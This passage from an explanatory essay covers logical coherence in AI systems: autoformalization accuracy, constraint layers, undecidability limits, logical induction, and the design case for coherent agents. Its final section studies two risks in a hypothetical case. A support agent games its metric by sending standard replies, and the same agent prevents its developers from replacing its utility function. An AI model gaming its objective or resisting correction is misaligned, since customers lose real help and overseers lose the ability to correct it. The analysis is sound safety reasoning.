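Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, later applied the method to real and fictional debates, including the arguments in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Unlike the sentences in the earlier test, these texts didn't follow rigid templates. Huntsman usually had a model build each graph 25 to 50 times and took the median for every pair. This removes much of the random variation but doesn't correct a misreading that the model repeats. The examples had no known correct graph, so they don't provide a success rate.

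The models in both studies are old, and newer results are mixed. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on translating sentences into first-order logic, a formal language for objects, properties and relations. It separates choosing the vocabulary from translating a sentence once the vocabulary is fixed, and concludes that the leading reasoning models are good at the second task.

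One of the studies behind that conclusion, *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), gave each model a list of symbols with their meanings, then used a solver to check whether its formula was equivalent to a reference. The check matters because a small error can change a formula's meaning. "Tom likes every cat that is red" should become "for everything, if it is a cat and red, then Tom likes it". Replacing "if … then" with "and" changes the meaning to "everything is a red cat that Tom likes".

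Researchers know much less about how well models choose the vocabulary. Brunello and colleagues found no study that directly evaluates this step. They show that "every student passed some exam" has several valid translations, including one that uses a relation between students and exams and one that uses a single property, "passed some exam". Either is acceptable alone, but mixing them can hide a contradiction. A system might store "every student passed some exam" with probability 0.9 using the single property, and "some student passed no exam" with probability 0.9 using the relation. Unless a rule connects the two vocabularies, a solver will classify these probabilities as coherent.

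Errors are also more common on harder material. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports a best pass rate of 20.3 per cent on a logic textbook, for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7. When models worked as agents, more of their formal code compiled but the pass rate did not rise, apparently because compiler errors reveal faulty syntax but not a wrong meaning. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) describes the same kind of failure, in which a program runs but encodes a different problem. Developers have since released stronger models, so the rate may now be higher.

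In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) identifies translation as the main bottleneck. Language models sometimes added assumptions that the contract didn't contain. A solver that used only the stated premises often marked conclusions as undetermined when a language model had accepted them. This was logically correct, but people reading a contract also rely on unstated assumptions, and the system has to learn which ones to include.

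*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that an ambiguous sentence may not translate to a single formal statement. A system could ask the user which meaning they intended, but it would first have to detect the ambiguity.

Automatic checks can catch some of these mistakes. According to Brunello and colleagues, some systems translate a formula back into English, formalise the English again, and use a solver to compare the two formulas. Other systems ask a language model to judge the translation, which covers more kinds of error but gives no formal guarantee.

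### Rules over a fixed list of variables

Once the variables and rules are fixed, a system can enforce logical consistency exactly. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes a layer called CCN+ that orders the variables and adjusts the network's predictions one at a time. CASPER, the layer from the Warcraft experiment, works similarly.

Early decisions can leave no permitted value for a later one. Suppose the rules are "if A, then C" and "if B, then not C". If the layer has already made A and B both true, neither value of C is permitted. To prevent this, a preparation step derives the implied rule "not both A and B" before the system runs, and the layer applies that rule when deciding B. The preparation step does the same for every variable, so any permitted set of early decisions can be completed.

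This preparation can require a lot of computation. Konathala and colleagues prove that the amount grows at most in proportion to k^(w+1), where k is the largest number of values a variable can have and w is the largest number of earlier variables that constrain any one variable, including through derived rules. For k = 9, k^(w+1) is 729 when w = 2 and about 31 billion when w = 10.

Their Warcraft results also show that a network trained with such a layer doesn't necessarily learn the rules. On 12 × 12 maps, every path was valid while the layer was in place. When the researchers trained a network with the layer and then removed it, only 60.5 per cent of paths were valid, compared with 62.5 per cent for a network trained without it. Adding the layer only after training worked almost as well as training with it, producing optimal paths 78.3 per cent of the time compared with 78.7 per cent.

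Even checking whether a large set of rules is consistent can be difficult. The rules are consistent if some combination of true and false values makes them all true. Deciding whether one exists is an NP-complete problem, which means that a proposed combination is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems with no known fast method. Modern solvers handle many large cases well, so the limit concerns the worst cases.

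### Statements in general

No program can decide, for every pair of first-order statements, whether the two are equivalent, however much computing time it has. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is provable. A statement is provable exactly when it is equivalent to "everything is identical to itself", so a program that could check equivalence could also check provability. Therefore, no conversion step can bring all equivalent statements, and only those, to the same standard form.

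Fully coherent probabilities are impossible too if the statements include all of arithmetic. Suppose a program computed such probabilities and gave the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. We could go through the statements in order and add each one or its negation to a list, whichever was more probable together with everything already on the list. The statements on the list would always have a joint probability above zero, so they would never contradict each other, and the list would eventually include every arithmetical statement or its negation. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936, rules out any program that does this.

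Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) explain in *Inductive Coherence* that a fully coherent system would have to give probability 1 to the output of any program that eventually stops, before running the program, because arithmetic can prove what that output is. They add that a method whose probabilities become coherent only in the limit guarantees little about its earlier probabilities.

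### What logical induction achieves

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces full coherence with a standard that a program can meet. The program assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. As in the Dutch book argument, each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true.

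A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to calculate each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. It exploits the prices if it makes unlimited profits while its possible losses stay limited. For example, if the price of a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.50 forever, a trader could buy one ticket a day and, once the theorem had been proved, gain 0.50 on each.

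Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing collection of trading strategies into a single trader, then searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

The prices also provably converge, and they are coherent in the limit. Suppose two statements can't both be true, but the price of a ticket on "one or the other" stays 0.05 below the sum of their separate prices. A trader could buy that ticket and sell one on each statement every day, making 0.05 each time. The profit would grow without limit, which the standard forbids, so the gap has to shrink to zero.

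A logical inductor can also learn a pattern before its individual instances are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For every large enough n, the inductor gives a high probability to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if running the program on that input would take far longer.

But the theorems don't establish when that day will come. The standard forbids only unlimited profits, which finitely many days of bad prices can't produce. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers, such as 0.9 for both a statement and its negation, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor.

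There can't even be a general formula for how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every statement and every threshold below 1, a day after which the statement's price stays above the threshold if the statement is provable. We could then test whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking its price after the computed days for thresholds closer and closer to 1. If the statement is provable, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, so a check eventually finds the price below one of the thresholds. This method would decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible.

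Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and offer it as a theoretical model. Unlike a softmax or a stored distribution, the algorithm is not coherent from the first answer, but it covers every statement in the language rather than a fixed list.

### Should designers want coherent agents?

One argument for built-in coherence is that it makes an agent easier to predict. If an agent ranks 50 options by fixed utilities, an overseer can work out the whole ranking from at most 237 well-chosen comparisons, and so predict all 1,225 pairwise choices. Without transitivity, the overseer might have to test every pair. People can also inspect the probabilities and utilities that an explicit agent stores, although this helps only if they understand what the variables mean.

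Garrabrant and colleagues expect reliable systems to be easier to build if scientists can relate practical approximations to ideal algorithms that behave well in principle. Their theorems don't show how close an approximation has to be for this to work.

However, enforcing coherence can remove a useful warning of errors. In Potash's study, answers that contradicted each other were much more likely to be inaccurate. Projection would turn answers of 0.7 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite into 0.55 and 0.45, so an overseer would no longer see the contradiction. A designer who repairs answers should therefore keep the originals for monitoring. The negation rule produces no contradictory originals, so checking for errors requires some other test.

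More seriously, coherence can make an agent better at pursuing a wrong objective. Suppose a company wants its support agent to solve customers' problems, but the agent's utility function counts closed requests. Careful help closes 20 requests a day and solves all 20 problems, while sending everyone a standard reply closes 60 and solves 6. An agent that wavered, using each approach half the time, would solve 13 problems a day on average. One that always maximised its utility would send only standard replies and solve 6.

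The agent might also resist correction. Suppose the developers plan to replace the utility function with one that counts solved problems. The replacement would reduce the daily result, as measured by the current function, from 60 to 20. If the actions the agent evaluates include preventing the replacement, the maximisation step will favour that action for the same reason that it favours the standard reply.

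The danger comes from combining a wrong utility function with a wide range of actions and an effective search, not from coherence alone. An agent that ranks only "take the train" and "take a taxi" can be perfectly coherent without being able to interfere with its developers. Incoherence doesn't reliably make an agent safe either, since an agent with inconsistent preferences can still cause harm, and people can exploit the inconsistencies.

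The case for building in coherence is stronger for beliefs than for choices. A system that only reports probabilities, as the Scientist AI Predictor is meant to, can be coherent without maximising a utility function. Someone could still connect it to an agent that does maximise one, and more coherent forecasts would then make that agent more effective. For systems that act, a cautious designer could build in expected-utility choice only over a short list of human-approved actions, excluding decisions about changing the utility function.
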